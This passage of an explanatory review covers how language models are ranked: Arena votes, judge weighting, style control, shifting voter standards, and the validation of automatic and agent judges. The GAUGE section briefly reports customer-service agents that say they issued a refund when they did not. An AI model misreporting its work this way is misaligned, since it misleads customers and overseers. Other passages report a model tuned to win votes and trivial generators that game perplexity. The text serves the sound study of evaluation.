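The method guarantees that, with a probability the researcher chooses, such as 95%, all the sets contain their models' true ranks at once. This is a stronger guarantee than Arena's rank spreads offer, because they use a separate margin for each model. It holds even if the automatic judge matches people badly, because a bad judge only makes the sets wider. But the guarantee is only approximate with a finite number of human votes, and it assumes that the votes are honest and that prompts and voters come from an unchanging population. The "true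 rank" is a model's place by average win rate, which may not match the head-to-head majorities.

Chatzi and colleagues tried the method on 12 models, using Arena votes and three automatic judges. Their baseline was a ranking based on 6,336 human votes. They repeated the sampling 1,000 times and recorded each model's most frequent rank. With GPT-4's judgements alone, this rank differed from the baseline for 7 of the 12 models, including the top two. With 990 human votes added, it differed for 3. The sets from GPT-4 alone were narrower than those that included human votes, so the less accurate ranking looked more certain. Adding judgements from GPT-4 or Claude 3 Opus improved on the human votes alone, but adding judgements from the weaker GPT-3.5 did not.

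### Weighting judges without human votes

Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, use several automatic judges and no human votes. They extend the Bradley-Terry formula with a number *g* for each judge:

P(the judge prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*g*(a − b))),

where a and b are the two models' scores. A judge with a high *g* responds strongly to differences between models, while one with a *g* near zero chooses almost at random. The researchers estimate the scores and every judge's *g* together by maximum likelihood, which is the same as minimizing log loss on the observed judgements. In one experiment, *g* ranged from 0.05 to 3.5. For two models half a unit apart, the least sensitive judge would prefer the better one 50.6% of the time and the most sensitive one 85% of the time.

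Pooling such judges with equal weight biases the scores, and more data doesn't remove the bias. In simulations, the confidence intervals from the ordinary formula contained the true scores less and less often as comparisons accumulated, because the intervals narrowed around biased estimates. The intervals from the extended formula contained the true scores about 95% of the time.

Xu and colleagues prove that with enough comparisons their estimates approach the true scores and their margins of error become accurate, if the formula is right and the judges err independently. But those true scores describe the preferences that the judges share, which may differ from people's preferences. The researchers caution that *g* does not measure correctness. If nine judges prefer long answers and a tenth chooses as Arena's voters do, the method will rank the models mostly by length and treat the tenth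 judge as unreliable. Chatzi and colleagues can detect such a shared preference because they have human votes to compare it with.

The researchers tested the method on 20 early chatbots from Arena. Their ranking had a Spearman correlation of 0.996 with the one from human votes, compared with 0.970 when they weighted ten judges equally. The improvement may be real, but the models differed so widely in ability, from GPT-4 to the original LLaMA-13B, that even equal weighting came close to a perfect correlation. The new method also moved GPT-4 from third place to first, which the researchers present as a correction. But GPT-4 scored 0.728 and Claude-v1 scored 0.725, each with a margin of error of about 0.21, so Claude-v1 could almost as easily have ranked higher.

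### Using a model only to choose the prompts

An automatic judge can also reduce the number of human votes needed by helping to choose the prompts. In *Sample Efficient Ranking of Language Models Using Pairwise Comparisons* (Basu Roy Chowdhury, Kidambi and colleagues, 2026), a language model predicts which prompts are likely to produce a clear preference, and people then judge the answers to those prompts. Weighting the votes corrects for the uneven choice of prompts, so the result still applies to the original mix of prompts.

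Their test for each pair works like a series of bets. A gambler starts with a stake of 1 and bets that people prefer A. For example, each vote for A might multiply the stake by 1.2, and each vote for B might multiply it by 0.8. If both models are equally likely to win a vote, the stake stays the same on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The researchers run a second series of bets on B and stop when either stake reaches 20. If A wins 60% of votes, this takes about 150 votes on average, not counting any reduction from choosing better prompts.

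An analyst can therefore check the results after every vote without raising the risk of mistaking luck for a lead. If one model really is better, the chance of stopping and naming the other is at most 5%, however poor the language model's predictions are. Bad predictions only waste votes. (For two models that are exactly level, keeping the risk of naming either one below 5% requires a stake of 40.)

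To rank many models, the researchers feed these verdicts into a sorting algorithm, which doesn't need to compare every pair. They obtained accurate rankings with about 7% to 22% of the full number of evaluations. Sorting assumes that the preferences form a consistent order, so if they form a cycle, the result would depend on which pairs the algorithm compared. Whoever uses the method must also control the prompts. A company with a fixed list of test questions already does, but Arena would have to stop letting visitors ask whatever they like, at least when collecting votes for this method.

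## What sways votes apart from the content of the answer

An answer can win votes because of its length, layout or tone, even if its content is no better than the other answer's. Voters have little else to judge when the prompt is only a greeting such as "hi there". The 2025 Arena votes that Jung and colleagues analysed included more than 1,000 such prompts. The models' replies often barely differed, yet voters named a winner 79% of the time, compared with 72.5% for all prompts.

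Jung and colleagues think these choices were arbitrary. If so, they narrow the gaps between models without favouring any of them, as other random votes do. But voters may share a preference for the livelier greeting, which would help some models at the expense of others. Arena has tried to measure such preferences and remove their effect from its scores.

### Adjusting scores for length and formatting

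LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced an adjustment called style control. Users had wondered why GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap model, ranked so high and why Claude ranked so low. LMSYS suspected that voters were rewarding long, heavily formatted answers, so it added four features to the Bradley-Terry formula: an answer's length in tokens and its numbers of headers, lists and bold passages. If a and b are the models' scores, then

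log-odds that A beats B = (a − b) + g₁z₁ + g₂z₂ + g₃z₃ + g₄z₄.

Each z measures how much more of a feature A's answer has than B's, and each g measures how strongly that feature is associated with winning. The computer estimates the scores and the four g's together. To calculate z, LMSYS starts with the relative difference,

(amount in A − amount in B) / (amount in A + amount in B),

and then rescales it so that the features are comparable. For answers of 500 and 520 tokens the relative difference is 0.02, while for answers of 20 and 40 tokens it is 0.33, although the gap is 20 tokens in both cases.

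Length had by far the largest effect:

| Features in the formula | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

The formatting effects are much smaller when the formula includes length, because long answers tend to have more formatting. If one unit of z is one standard deviation, as is usual after such rescaling, a model gains about 43 points when its answers are one standard deviation longer than its opponent's. It would then win 56% of decisive votes against an equally strong model with similar formatting. Those 43 points are about half the gap between the first and 100th models in Arena's November table.

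The adjustment moved several models a long way. At the time, models with overlapping margins of error could share a rank, so many were listed as sixth:

| Model | Unadjusted rank | Adjusted for length | Adjusted for formatting | Adjusted for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
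| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

On difficult prompts, GPT-4o-mini fell from fourth to eleventh and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from second to a tie for first. LMSYS also writes that Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially, but its tables show the model's rank unchanged overall and only one place higher on difficult prompts.

### What an adjusted score means

Style control appears to be the default on most of Arena's text rankings. In August 2025, Arena announced that its search ranking would default to ordinary Bradley-Terry, without style control, because style had different effects there. This implies that other rankings used the adjusted version. Arena has published its style control code. After the user andreferretti reported in *Text style control is out of sync* (2026) that the published data lacked a model in the site's top ten, Arena's staff updated the data. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown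 Technical Report* (2025) describes a rival leaderboard that also uses style control. Arena later added terms to the same formula to correct for which answer is on the left and for models from the same company.

The gap between two adjusted scores gives the odds that one model beats the other when their answers have the same length and formatting. Real answers usually differ in both, so adjusted scores don't directly estimate which model most people prefer. Suppose A leads B by 7 points after adjustment, but B's answers are typically half a standard deviation longer. The extra length is worth about 22 points to B, so B would win about 52% of the actual votes. If the November text scores were adjusted, the win rates calculated from them earlier also apply to answers that match in style. The unadjusted ranking or the direct votes are better for finding out which model voters actually preferred.

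The adjusted ranking is meant to reflect the quality of the content more closely, but it does so only if length and formatting are separate from quality. A letter to the landlord may be longer because it includes the legal deadline and a request for a repair date. Style control would take away some of the credit for both, and for any clear layout that helps the tenant find the deadline. LMSYS acknowledges that what counts as a distortion is "to some extent up to our interpretation".

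The formula's estimate of the effect of length may partly or entirely reflect the effect of useful content. The estimate comes mostly from comparing votes on the same two models when one of them writes more than usual, and its answer may be longer because it includes more useful content. LMSYS gives the example of a reasoning question, where a step-by-step explanation could make an answer both longer and better. If useful content accounts for half of the association, style control subtracts 43 points from a model whose answers are one standard deviation longer, when it should subtract about 22.

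An experiment could distinguish between the two explanations. Researchers would write a short and a long version of each answer with the same information, then choose at random which one a voter sees. LMSYS called its analysis observational and said it hoped to run randomized trials. Until someone runs them, a lead that appears in both the adjusted and the unadjusted ranking is more reliable than one that appears in only one.

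### Tone, and a model tuned to win votes

Style control can also remove too little of style's effect on votes, because it adjusts only for the features it measures. In April 2025, LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* added emojis and tone to those features. A language model sorted answers into five tones, from very negative to very positive. Very positive answers won 64% of votes against neutral ones and 78% against negative ones.

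Those win rates exaggerate the effect of tone, because cheerful answers may have come from stronger models or been longer. The regression accounts for both, and its coefficients were 0.029 for a very positive tone, −0.026 for a neutral one and 0.238 for length. The number of emojis made almost no difference. Tone is also hard to separate from content. Very negative answers won 65% of votes against merely negative ones, but a voter could prefer a very negative answer because it is right. LMArena's example of one bluntly corrects a nonsensical question about moving Egypt across the Golden Gate Bridge.

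After the adjustment, Claude 3.7 rose, while Grok-3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick fell. The Meta model was already controversial because, as the programmer Simon Willison (2025) noted, the version Meta entered on Arena, Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental, was not the one it released to the public. In a statement that Willison reproduced on 8 April, LMArena called the ranked version "a customized model to optimize for human preference" and wrote that Meta should have made this clearer. It added that Meta's interpretation of the platform's policy "did not match what we expect from model providers".

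LMArena published more than 2,000 of the model's battles so that people could read the answers. It also announced that it would rank the public version separately and promised to change its policies. Tuning a model for votes is a different problem from the private testing of 27 Meta variants that *The Leaderboard Illusion* reported, because a company can do it without testing any other models.

The experimental model fell after the adjustment for style, which suggests that style won it some of its votes. In an example that LMArena later published with its ranking code, ordinary Bradley-Terry still put the model in the top ten. Neither result shows that its answers had worse content than its rivals' answers. LMArena also had an interest in showing that it could correct for style, because critics were questioning whether its ranking rewarded anything but style.

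The policy in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, updated in April 2026, limits the leaderboard to generally available models, so readers can use the models they see ranked. However, a developer can still tune a model for votes and then release that version.

### When charts and correctness favour different answers

None of these adjustments measures whether an answer is correct. *DSArena* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared presentation with correctness more directly, using data analysis reports. Users of the site submitted a question and a dataset, and two AI agents each analysed the data and wrote a report, 13 pages long on average. Users then chose between the reports without knowing which models had produced them. Over four months, 779 people cast 2,038 votes on 12 models.

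Of the 1,751 votes that came with a reason, 61% cited completeness, 48% accuracy and 32% better charts. Claude Opus 5 led the overall ranking, but GPT-5.6 Sol led among votes that cited accuracy. The researchers also measured nine features of each analysis and estimated their effects together, after accounting for which models were competing. An increase of one standard deviation in the number of figures multiplied an analysis's odds of winning by 1.68. The same increase multiplied the odds by 1.58 for tables and 1.59 for the time the agent spent. The number of words had no clear effect, unlike length on Arena, perhaps because tables and figures were a more visible sign of thoroughness.

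Extra figures may contain extra analysis, so these numbers don't show that voters were choosing appearance over content. The researchers therefore had three language models judge 500 of the pairs. The judges agreed with the human voters about two thirds of the time. In 37 pairs, the judges agreed that one report had better figures and the other was more correct:

| Who chose | Share choosing the report labelled more correct |
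|---|---|
| Human voters | 40.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 78.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 67.6% |
| MiMo V2.6 Pro | 78.4% |

In one of the 500 pairs, a voter preferred the survival analysis (a study of how long it takes for an event to happen) with stronger charts, but all three judges preferred the other analysis. Two of them explained that the one they chose dealt properly with cases in which the event had not yet happened, and did not treat a non-significant difference as proof that two groups were the same. A user who wants a quick view of the results could easily miss either point.

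This is the closest test so far of whether voters choose presentation over correctness, but it is weak. The human figure is 15 of 37, with a 95% interval from about 26% to 57%, so voters may have been evenly split. The correctness labels also came from the same three judges whose choices the researchers were comparing with people's, so the judges' high scores partly reflect agreement with themselves. A statistician would have to check the 37 pairs independently to establish which reports were more correct.

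Sun and colleagues also say that people chose the report with more figures 13 percentage points more often than the judges did, and the one with more pages 11 points more often. These two gaps may not hold for the whole site, because the 500 pairs seem unusual. People chose the report with more pages in 69% of those pairs but in only 50% of all 2,038 votes, and a random sample would almost never differ this much. The researchers built the site and propose its votes as training data, which gives them a reason to emphasize what automatic judges miss. Their result on correctness does not obviously serve that interest, since it makes the human votes look less reliable.

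### Harsher verdicts on unchanged models

Voters' standards can change over time even if their tastes do not. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* tests this with 1,260,967 Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024, following 2,231 pairs of models over time. The models themselves stayed the same, as dated versions of GPT-4 and models with published weights do, so changes in the verdicts on a pair could not come from changes in the models.

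They describe a voter as having a threshold *r*, the quality that an answer must reach to be acceptable. The voter chooses "both are bad" if

max(quality of A, quality of B) < *r*.

If *r* rises, some votes that would have named a winner become "both are bad", even though the voter's preference between the two answers is the same as before. The votes changed in roughly this way:

| Change per month, in percentage points | May 2023 to August 2024 | January to August 2024 |
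|---|---|---|
| "Both are bad" | +1.71 | +1.91 |
| One answer wins | −1.62 | −1.96 |
| Tie | −0.09 | +0.05 |
| Stronger model's share of decisive votes | +0.13 | 0.00 |

"Both are bad" made up 17.1% of these votes on average. Its share rose between mid-2023 and 2024 in all 14 pairs with at least 50 votes in each period, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

Over about seven months in 2024, rejections of both answers became roughly 14 points more common, but the stronger model's share of decisive votes was stable, moving by at most 1.9 points in either direction according to its 95% interval. That share was less stable in 2023. It fell by as much as 9.4 points in the first months, when there were few votes on a small set of early models, and then partly recovered.

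Harder prompts could also make voters reject more answers. But the monthly rise was still 1.57 points after the researchers accounted for each prompt's language, subject, difficulty and length, and 1.30 points among easy, single-question prompts in English. It was 1.41 points for pairs of date-stamped OpenAI and Anthropic models, which makes hidden changes to the models an unlikely explanation. Changes to Arena's website did not explain it either. The data do not include the text of the prompts, however, so the researchers could not check verdicts on identical questions.

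New users with higher standards might also have replaced more tolerant ones. To test this, the researchers compared each voter's earlier and later votes. Among 24,508 voters active for at least a month, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.90 points a month, and by 2.30 when the same voter judged the same pair more than a month apart. Newcomers' first votes also became 1.25 points more likely to reject both answers with each passing month. The researchers identified voters by internet address, so some "voters" may have been several people on one network.

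By August 2024, the average model on the site had an expected score of 78% against the average model of May 2023. Yet voters rejected both answers in 20.6% of all battles, slightly more than the 19.4% at the start. Seeing a strong model in one battle did not make voters harsher in the next, so they seem to have adjusted slowly to better AI rather than reacted to the last answer they read. The votes can't show whether people demanded more from an answer or read it more closely and noticed more faults.

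This matters to a developer who tracks how often people reject its model's answers. Of 18 unchanged models with enough votes, 17 showed a significant rise in "both are bad" votes, so their developers could have concluded that the models were getting worse. The remedy is to keep some unchanged reference models in the comparisons:

corrected change = change for the model − change for the reference models over the same period.

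If rejections rise by 9 points for a developer's model and by 8 points for the reference models, only 1 point is left to explain. To test this, the researchers estimated the monthly changes from pairs without the model in question, and the average rise fell from 1.40 points a month to 0.19.

Old votes are better evidence of which of two models people prefer than of whether either was good enough, because relative verdicts need less correction. But Arena's ordinary scores also depend partly on whether voters find the answers good enough, because a vote of "both are bad" counts as half a win for each model. Suppose the stronger of two models wins 66.5% of decisive votes, those that pick a winner, however harsh voters are. If 64% of all votes are decisive, the half wins reduce its lead to about 75 points. If voters become harsher and only 50% are decisive, the lead shrinks to about 58, even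 though nobody has changed their mind about which model is better.

Votes from direct chats, which Arena has counted since May 2026, have the opposite effect. Arena says all of them name a winner, so a larger share of these votes would widen the gaps between models. Either change can leave the order of two models the same, but analysts can't safely compare the sizes of leads from different years unless they use only votes that name a winner. The voters in the study judged models from 2023 and 2024, so it is unknown how fast standards are rising in 2026.

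### Who votes

Different people may want different things from a chatbot, and Arena does not choose its voters. Prolific's *HUMAINE* instead recruited more than 20,000 people in the United States and Britain to compare 27 models. It aimed for about 1,000 participants in each of 22 groups, defined by age, ethnicity or political affiliation. Participants chose their own topics and had to exchange at least three messages with the models. They then picked an overall winner and compared the models on four qualities, including communication style and trust.

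Prolific fitted a version of the Bradley-Terry formula in which a model's strength depends on the voter:

strength for this voter = average strength + (age adjustment + ethnicity adjustment + politics adjustment) / √3.

The method shrinks an adjustment towards zero when there is little evidence for it, so a few unusual votes aren't mistaken for a difference between groups. Prolific then weighted the groups by their share of each country's population.

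Participants disagreed about models most by age in both countries, moderately by ethnicity and little by political affiliation. But the differences were too small to change the top of the ranking much. Gemini 2.5 Pro came first in 97% of the simulations that Prolific used to represent uncertainty. Votes also depended on what participants were asked to judge. They usually named an overall winner but often called a tie on trust, ethics and safety, possibly because many conversations gave them no reason to think about those issues.

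Prolific sells access to research participants, so it benefits if readers conclude that a leaderboard needs recruited voters. Its finding that the top ranks hardly depended on the group weakens the case for paying for a representative sample, which makes the finding more credible. But the finding may not hold for models of similar strength. Each group made about 1,000 judgements spread over 27 models, so a model gets only about 70 comparisons per group on average, and the shrinking makes the groups look more alike when data are scarce.

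People of different ages may also have asked about different things, so an age gap could come from the prompts even if younger and older people would have judged the same answers alike. Prolific plans to study how topics and demographic groups interact. Records of who voted can also be used to study voters' patterns, as an example in LMArena's ranking code does with PRISM, an older dataset of human preferences.

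### What people ask about

The mix of prompts can decide which model leads, even if every voter has the same tastes. Suppose model A wins 60% of its votes against model B on software prompts and 45% on everything else. If software makes up 30% of the prompts, A's overall win rate is 49.5%, so B leads. If software makes up 40%, A leads with 51%.

Software made up about 30% of the prompts in the 2025 data that Jung and colleagues studied. They attribute this to the number of developers and AI specialists among Arena's users. Some prompts came up repeatedly because people use them to test chatbots. Users asked 205 times, with small changes in wording, how many r's are in "strawberry".

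The researchers sorted the prompts into 53 categories and compared the ranking in each with the overall ranking. Spearman's correlation was above 0.93 for applied engineering, home maintenance, and servers and storage. It was only 0.60 for processing and analysing data, 0.70 for building the visible parts of websites, and 0.76 for simple factual questions. None of the eight Claude models was in the overall top 20, but three were in the top five for data processing. The researchers used a language model to explain those wins, and its output mostly attributed them to Claude's precision with structured data. That explanation is a guess based on the answers, since nobody asked the voters for their reasons.

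Some of this variation is probably chance. If the votes were spread evenly, each model would have about 70 decisive votes in each category, giving its win rate a standard error of about 6 percentage points. That is enough error to change many models' ranks between categories even if each model's true win rate were the same in all of them. A fair test would compare each correlation with the highest one that could be expected given the sampling noise in a category of that size.

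MiniMax-M1, a model from the Chinese company MiniMax, ranked 19th overall but first in mathematics, where it won 138 votes and lost 30, a margin too large for chance to explain. It ranked fourth for giving correct answers, so its first place in mathematics probably reflects both accuracy and the way it explained its working. When both models solved a mathematical problem correctly, a language model labelled 50% of the winning answers notably concise and 48% notably detailed. The length that helps an answer win therefore seems to depend on the question, but style control applies the same average effect of length to every question.

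Jung and colleagues use these differences to argue for a tool they built, which ranks models by the categories users choose and the weight they give each one. Someone choosing a model for data processing would learn more from that ranking than from Arena's overall one, provided the tool shows how few votes each category has.

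## Why conversation and open-ended writing are hard to validate

A vote on a letter or a long conversation can't be checked against a correct answer, as a vote on a math problem can, because many different responses would be good. Researchers usually ask several people to judge the same responses instead. Arena's votes rarely allow this because each live prompt usually gets one vote, from the person who wrote it.

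### One vote per prompt

For the ranking itself, one vote per prompt is efficient. Suppose *q* is the share of people who would prefer model A on a given prompt, and an analyst spreads *N* votes over prompts with *m* votes each. Then

variance of A's win rate = (*m* × variance of *q* + average of *q*(1 − *q*)) / *N*.

This is smallest when *m* is 1, because every vote then also samples a new request.

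A single vote per prompt hides how much *q*, the share of people who prefer model A, varies between prompts. If A wins 57% of the votes, 57% of people might prefer A on each prompt, or everyone might prefer A on 57% of prompts and B on the rest. A second vote on each prompt would let an analyst tell these cases apart, because two voters would agree 51% of the time in the first case and always in the second.

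A second voter who judges the same answers may not know the first voter's goal, so a disagreement between them could come from taste, error or a misunderstanding of the request. Researchers could reduce misunderstandings by asking users to write down their goal before they read the answers.

People also disagree when nobody has a private goal. In *RANKGEN*, Krishna, Chang and colleagues (2022) hired English teachers and writers to compare 200 pairs of continuations of passages from books and Wikipedia. Three people judged each pair, and all three agreed on 51% of pairs, compared with the 25% expected by chance (Fleiss's kappa was 0.35). When the judges preferred text from the paper's new system, 38% of their explanations cited its relevance to the passage, 32% its continuity, 8% its common sense and 5% its lack of repetition. An Arena vote would have recorded all of these as the same preference.

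### When two conversations diverge

Suppose model A replies to the tenant's first message with a letter, while model B replies with a question about whether she plans to renew her lease. Her next message goes to both models, so A may receive an answer to a question that wasn't in its conversation, or B may receive a request to shorten a letter it didn't write. From the second turn on, the models are responding to different conversation histories, and her vote compares two conversations rather than two answers to the same input.

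A researcher can't fix this afterwards by replaying the old conversation with a different model. The tenant wrote her second message in response to the first answers, and nobody knows what she would have written after different ones.

Conversations in Arena's January 2024 data averaged only 1.3 turns, so at least 70% of the votes followed a single exchange. The problem doesn't affect those votes, but they show little about how well a model asks questions, remembers details or corrects itself.

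The average is probably higher now, because since May 2026 the ranking has included comparisons that begin in longer direct chats. Both models in such a comparison continue the same chat, but the earlier answers may have come from another model, so the comparison still doesn't show how either would have handled the whole conversation.

### Asking three questions instead of one

Asking raters about several qualities separately can help show what their preference votes reflect. In the study that tested MAUVE, Pillutla and colleagues asked raters which of two continuations was more human-like, which was more interesting and which was more sensible, each on a five-point scale. The texts came from human writers and from eight combinations of a GPT-2 model and a sampling method. Each of the 36 possible pairs of sources received 90 ratings.

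The researchers fitted a separate ranking to the answers to each question and compared it with several automatic measures, using Spearman's correlation:

| Automatic measure | Human-like | Interesting | Sensible |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAUVE | 0.86 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| Generative perplexity | 0.81 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Share of distinct four-token phrases | 0.74 | 0.52 | 0.60 |

These figures are the lowest correlations that result from moving each automatic score up or down by one standard deviation. Each measure's scores are the same in all three columns, so the correlations can differ only because people ranked the systems differently on each question. If the researchers had asked only which text was better, the answers would have combined these qualities in unknown proportions.

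The correlations are less useful for choosing between the measures because, with only eight systems, swapping two pairs of neighbours in the ranking would account for the gap between 0.86 and 0.81.

### How a list of common words scored near the top

Generative perplexity measures how well a fixed language model, often GPT-2, predicts someone else's text:

perplexity = exp(−average of ln(probability of each token)).

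A perplexity of 20 means that the model was about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens each time. Predictable text is not necessarily good, although researchers often treat lower perplexity as better. Pillutla and colleagues showed this by generating gibberish whose perplexity (12.55) almost matched that of human writing (12.60).

Franca and Tong (2026), in *Hacking Generative Perplexity*, tested whether the measure is still misleading for newer models. They studied diffusion language models, which refine many words of a passage at once, and had them write without a prompt. They also built four generators that need no training. One simply repeats the 400 most common tokens in the same order:

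| Source of text | Perplexity (lower is better) | MAUVE (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Real web text | 17.1 | 1.00 |
| CoBit-M, a diffusion model | 19.3 | 0.31 |
| Repeated list of 400 tokens | 19.6 | 0.004 |
| Plaid, a diffusion model | 20.7 | 0.90 |
| Ordinary word-by-word model | 35.3 | 0.93 |

The repeated list had the second-best perplexity of the 16 generators. Researchers usually guard against repetitive text by also measuring the variety of tokens within each sample, but the list scored highest on that measure.

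Franca and Tong then asked four language models to judge pairs of texts. Three ranked all four artificial generators below every trained model. The fourth, MiniMax-M3, often rated both texts poor, which produced many ties and a ranking that barely separated good systems from bad ones.

Nine volunteers compared 35-word openings from 12 trained models and real web text, making 300 comparisons in all, to test whether the judges agreed with people. The judge Nemotron-3-Ultra's ranking of the 12 models had a correlation of 0.67 with the volunteers' ranking, while MiniMax-M3's correlation was close to zero. With only 12 models, the 95% interval around 0.67 is wide, from about 0.2 to 0.9. The volunteers also rated two of the models above real web text. That could be chance, since each source appeared in only about 46 comparisons, or 35 words may be too few for incoherence to show.

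A correlation of 0.67 is also weaker evidence for the judge than it seems, because perplexity, which a list of common words can fool, did about as well. By the published scores, its correlation with the human ranking of the same 12 models is 0.66. Perplexity and the best judge differed sharply only on the artificial generators, whose output the volunteers never saw. A human study meant to validate a measure should therefore include text that is bad in ways the measure might miss.

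Judging one text at a time also fails to penalize repetition, a weakness that Arena's votes share. Franca and Tong prove that a generator gets the highest possible average score from any such judge by always producing its best-scoring text. A chatbot that gave everyone the same excellent birthday poem could win every vote on birthday poems, even though it couldn't give anyone a second, different one.

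### Comparing several criteria without weights

If researchers measure several qualities, they still have to combine them or accept that some systems can't be ranked. Garces Arias, Blocher and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Multicriteria Evaluation of LLM-Generated Text*, take the second approach. Their method, generalised stochastic dominance, ranks one system above another only if it is better under every reasonable way of weighing the criteria.

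Suppose a judge grades letters from 1 to 5 for accuracy and for readability:

| | First prompt | Second prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | accuracy 4, readability 4 | accuracy 2, readability 3 |
| Model B | accuracy 2, readability 2 | accuracy 4, readability 3 |

B is more accurate on the second prompt. But A's better letter is at least as good as B's better letter on both criteria, and the same is true of their worse letters. So A comes out ahead overall, no matter how much weight a reader gives to accuracy or how much she values each step between grades.

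To state this generally, let *u* be any scale that turns a letter's grades into one number and never falls when a grade rises. A dominates B if

average of *u* for A ≥ average of *u* for B, for every such *u*.

A grade of 4 is better than a grade of 3, but the grades don't show by how much. For some automatic scores, the size of a gap is meaningful. For those scores, the method considers only scales that preserve the gaps, so fewer scales could contradict the verdict.

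If B's second letter had a readability grade of 5, neither model would dominate. Readers could prefer B if they wanted at least one superb letter, or A if they wanted to avoid unreadable ones. The method would return "not comparable", because choosing between the models would require a judgement about priorities.

This outcome becomes more likely as researchers add criteria. If each of five independent criteria is equally likely to favour either of two equally good models, all five will favour the same model only one time in 16. Real criteria usually overlap, so the true figure would be higher. A bad criterion can also prevent an obvious verdict. If perplexity were one of the criteria, Plaid could never dominate the repeated list of 400 tokens, because the list has better perplexity.

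To test for dominance in a sample, the researchers find the scale that is least favourable to A:

*D* = the smallest value of (average of *u* for A − average of *u* for B).

If *D* is zero or more, A dominates B in the sample. Resampling the data many times then shows which values of *D* would arise by chance.

Their study tested whether any of five ways of generating text from Qwen 2.5, a small language model, dominated human writing. For each of 50 prompts, it compared one human continuation with five generated ones, using an automatic score and grades from two of the researchers, who did not know where each text came from. All five tests were significant at the 5% level, so the researchers concluded that none of the methods dominated the human texts.

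That conclusion is modest because it doesn't mean the human texts dominated any of the others. It is also fragile. The researchers calculated that the result would stay significant if one of the 50 prompts came from some other population, but not if two did.

### Judging whether a conversation succeeded

Automatic measures of chatbot quality have matched human judgments poorly. *Correction of Errors in Preference Ratings from Automated Metrics for Text Generation* (Deriu, von Däniken and colleagues, 2023) compared popular measures with human verdicts on chatbots, summaries and translations. The measures and the human verdicts agreed on only about half of the pairs of systems. In about 30% of pairs the measure showed a significant difference that people had not found, and in 10% to 20% it favoured the system that people had judged worse. Some of the extra differences may be real. The chatbot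 data had 50 human ratings against 1,000 automatic ones, so the human ratings were less likely to reveal a small lead.

Language models can now judge whole conversations, but they have trouble with these too. *Calibrating LLM Judges for Human and AI Conversations* (Züfle, Schmidtová and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on 1,636 recorded conversations between strangers, most of them at least 25 minutes long. It compared the models' scores with ratings from the participants themselves, who knew what they had wanted from the conversation. The best model's scores correlated with those ratings at only 0.32.

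The judges did better when the researchers paired the most successful conversations with the least successful ones. The best judge picked the more successful conversation about 94% of the time, but always choosing the longer transcript was right 83% of the time. On more ordinary pairs, the best judge was right 66% of the time, and choosing the longer transcript was right 61% of the time.

The researchers also collected 200 voice calls in which a person booked or changed a flight with a human agent or one of four AI systems. Other people then compared calls about the same task:

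| Who or what chose | Matched the majority on who did the task better | Matched the majority on who sounded more human |
|---|---|---|
| Another human rater | 84% | 87% |
| Rule: choose the shorter call | 65% | 60% |
| Best automatic judge on each question | 65% | 67% |

No judge beat the shorter-call rule on the task, and only one beat it on sounding human. The judges were fairly small models, so stronger ones might do better.

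Strangers who talked for longer tended to rate their conversation as more successful, but in the other set of conversations, a long call about a flight often meant that something had gone wrong. This difference is further evidence against using a single correction for length, like the one in Arena's style control.

### Satisfied customers whose task failed

When an AI agent carries out a task, a program can often check the result, for example by looking in an airline's database to see whether the booking is correct. *GAUGE* (Bodhwani, Tran and Wei, 2026) used such checks to test ratings of customer-service agents. A language model played the customer, and three people who did not know the outcomes rated 150 of the conversations.

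The raters gave 40 of the 150 conversations a satisfaction score of at least 5 out of 7. The agent had failed the task in 23 of those 40 (57.5%), nearly the same rate as across all 150 (57.3%), so a high score did not indicate success. Because the sample is only 40 conversations, the 95% interval for their failure rate runs from about 42% to 71%, and satisfaction and success could still be moderately related in either direction. Ratings of clarity, respect and helpfulness did not indicate success any better.

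These raters were reading someone else's conversation, and no real customer was involved. A real customer would eventually discover that she had no flight booking, though perhaps only after she had rated the agent. The researchers also looked at conversations with a mathematics tutor. People rated 31 of these at least 8 out of 10, and 12 of those 31 had ended in a wrong answer. To tell whether the ratings were related to correctness, a reader would also need the error rate across all the tutoring conversations.

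An automatic judge was much better at screening out failed conversations when it could see the customer's goal and the agent's actions. Of all the conversations, 40.2% failed. The failure rate was 32.7% among those accepted by a judge that saw only the conversation, and 20.0% among those accepted by a judge that also saw the goal and actions. The extra evidence seems to matter because an agent can politely say it has issued a refund when it has not.

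The better-informed judge also ranked 25 agents almost in order of their verified success, with a correlation of 0.94. But it chose the worse agent in 31% of pairs whose success rates were less than 10 percentage points apart, compared with under 1% of the other pairs. A developer deciding whether to release a slightly improved agent is usually comparing two agents this close.

### What Arena's agent sessions add

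In June 2026 Arena introduced Agent Mode, in which an AI system works through a task with tools such as web search and a command line. These sessions are much longer than ordinary battles. In one week they averaged about 16.5 tool calls each, according to Arena (2026).

Arena doesn't ask users of Agent Mode to choose between two agents. It assigns models to sessions at random, records what happens and compares the averages:

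effect of a model = average outcome with that model − average outcome across all models.

Random assignment largely solves the problem of diverging conversations. It gives each model a similar mix of users and tasks, so the averages are comparable even if the sessions develop in different directions.

The drawback is that differences between tasks no longer cancel out as they do when two models answer the same prompt. Detecting a difference between success rates of 60% and 62% takes about 9,300 sessions per model, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm and 80% chance of detecting a real difference. Arena (2026) had recorded 1,793,983 sessions with 49 models by 13 August, or about 37,000 per model on average. That is enough if at least a quarter of sessions produce a usable outcome.

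Arena now combines four signals into one score:

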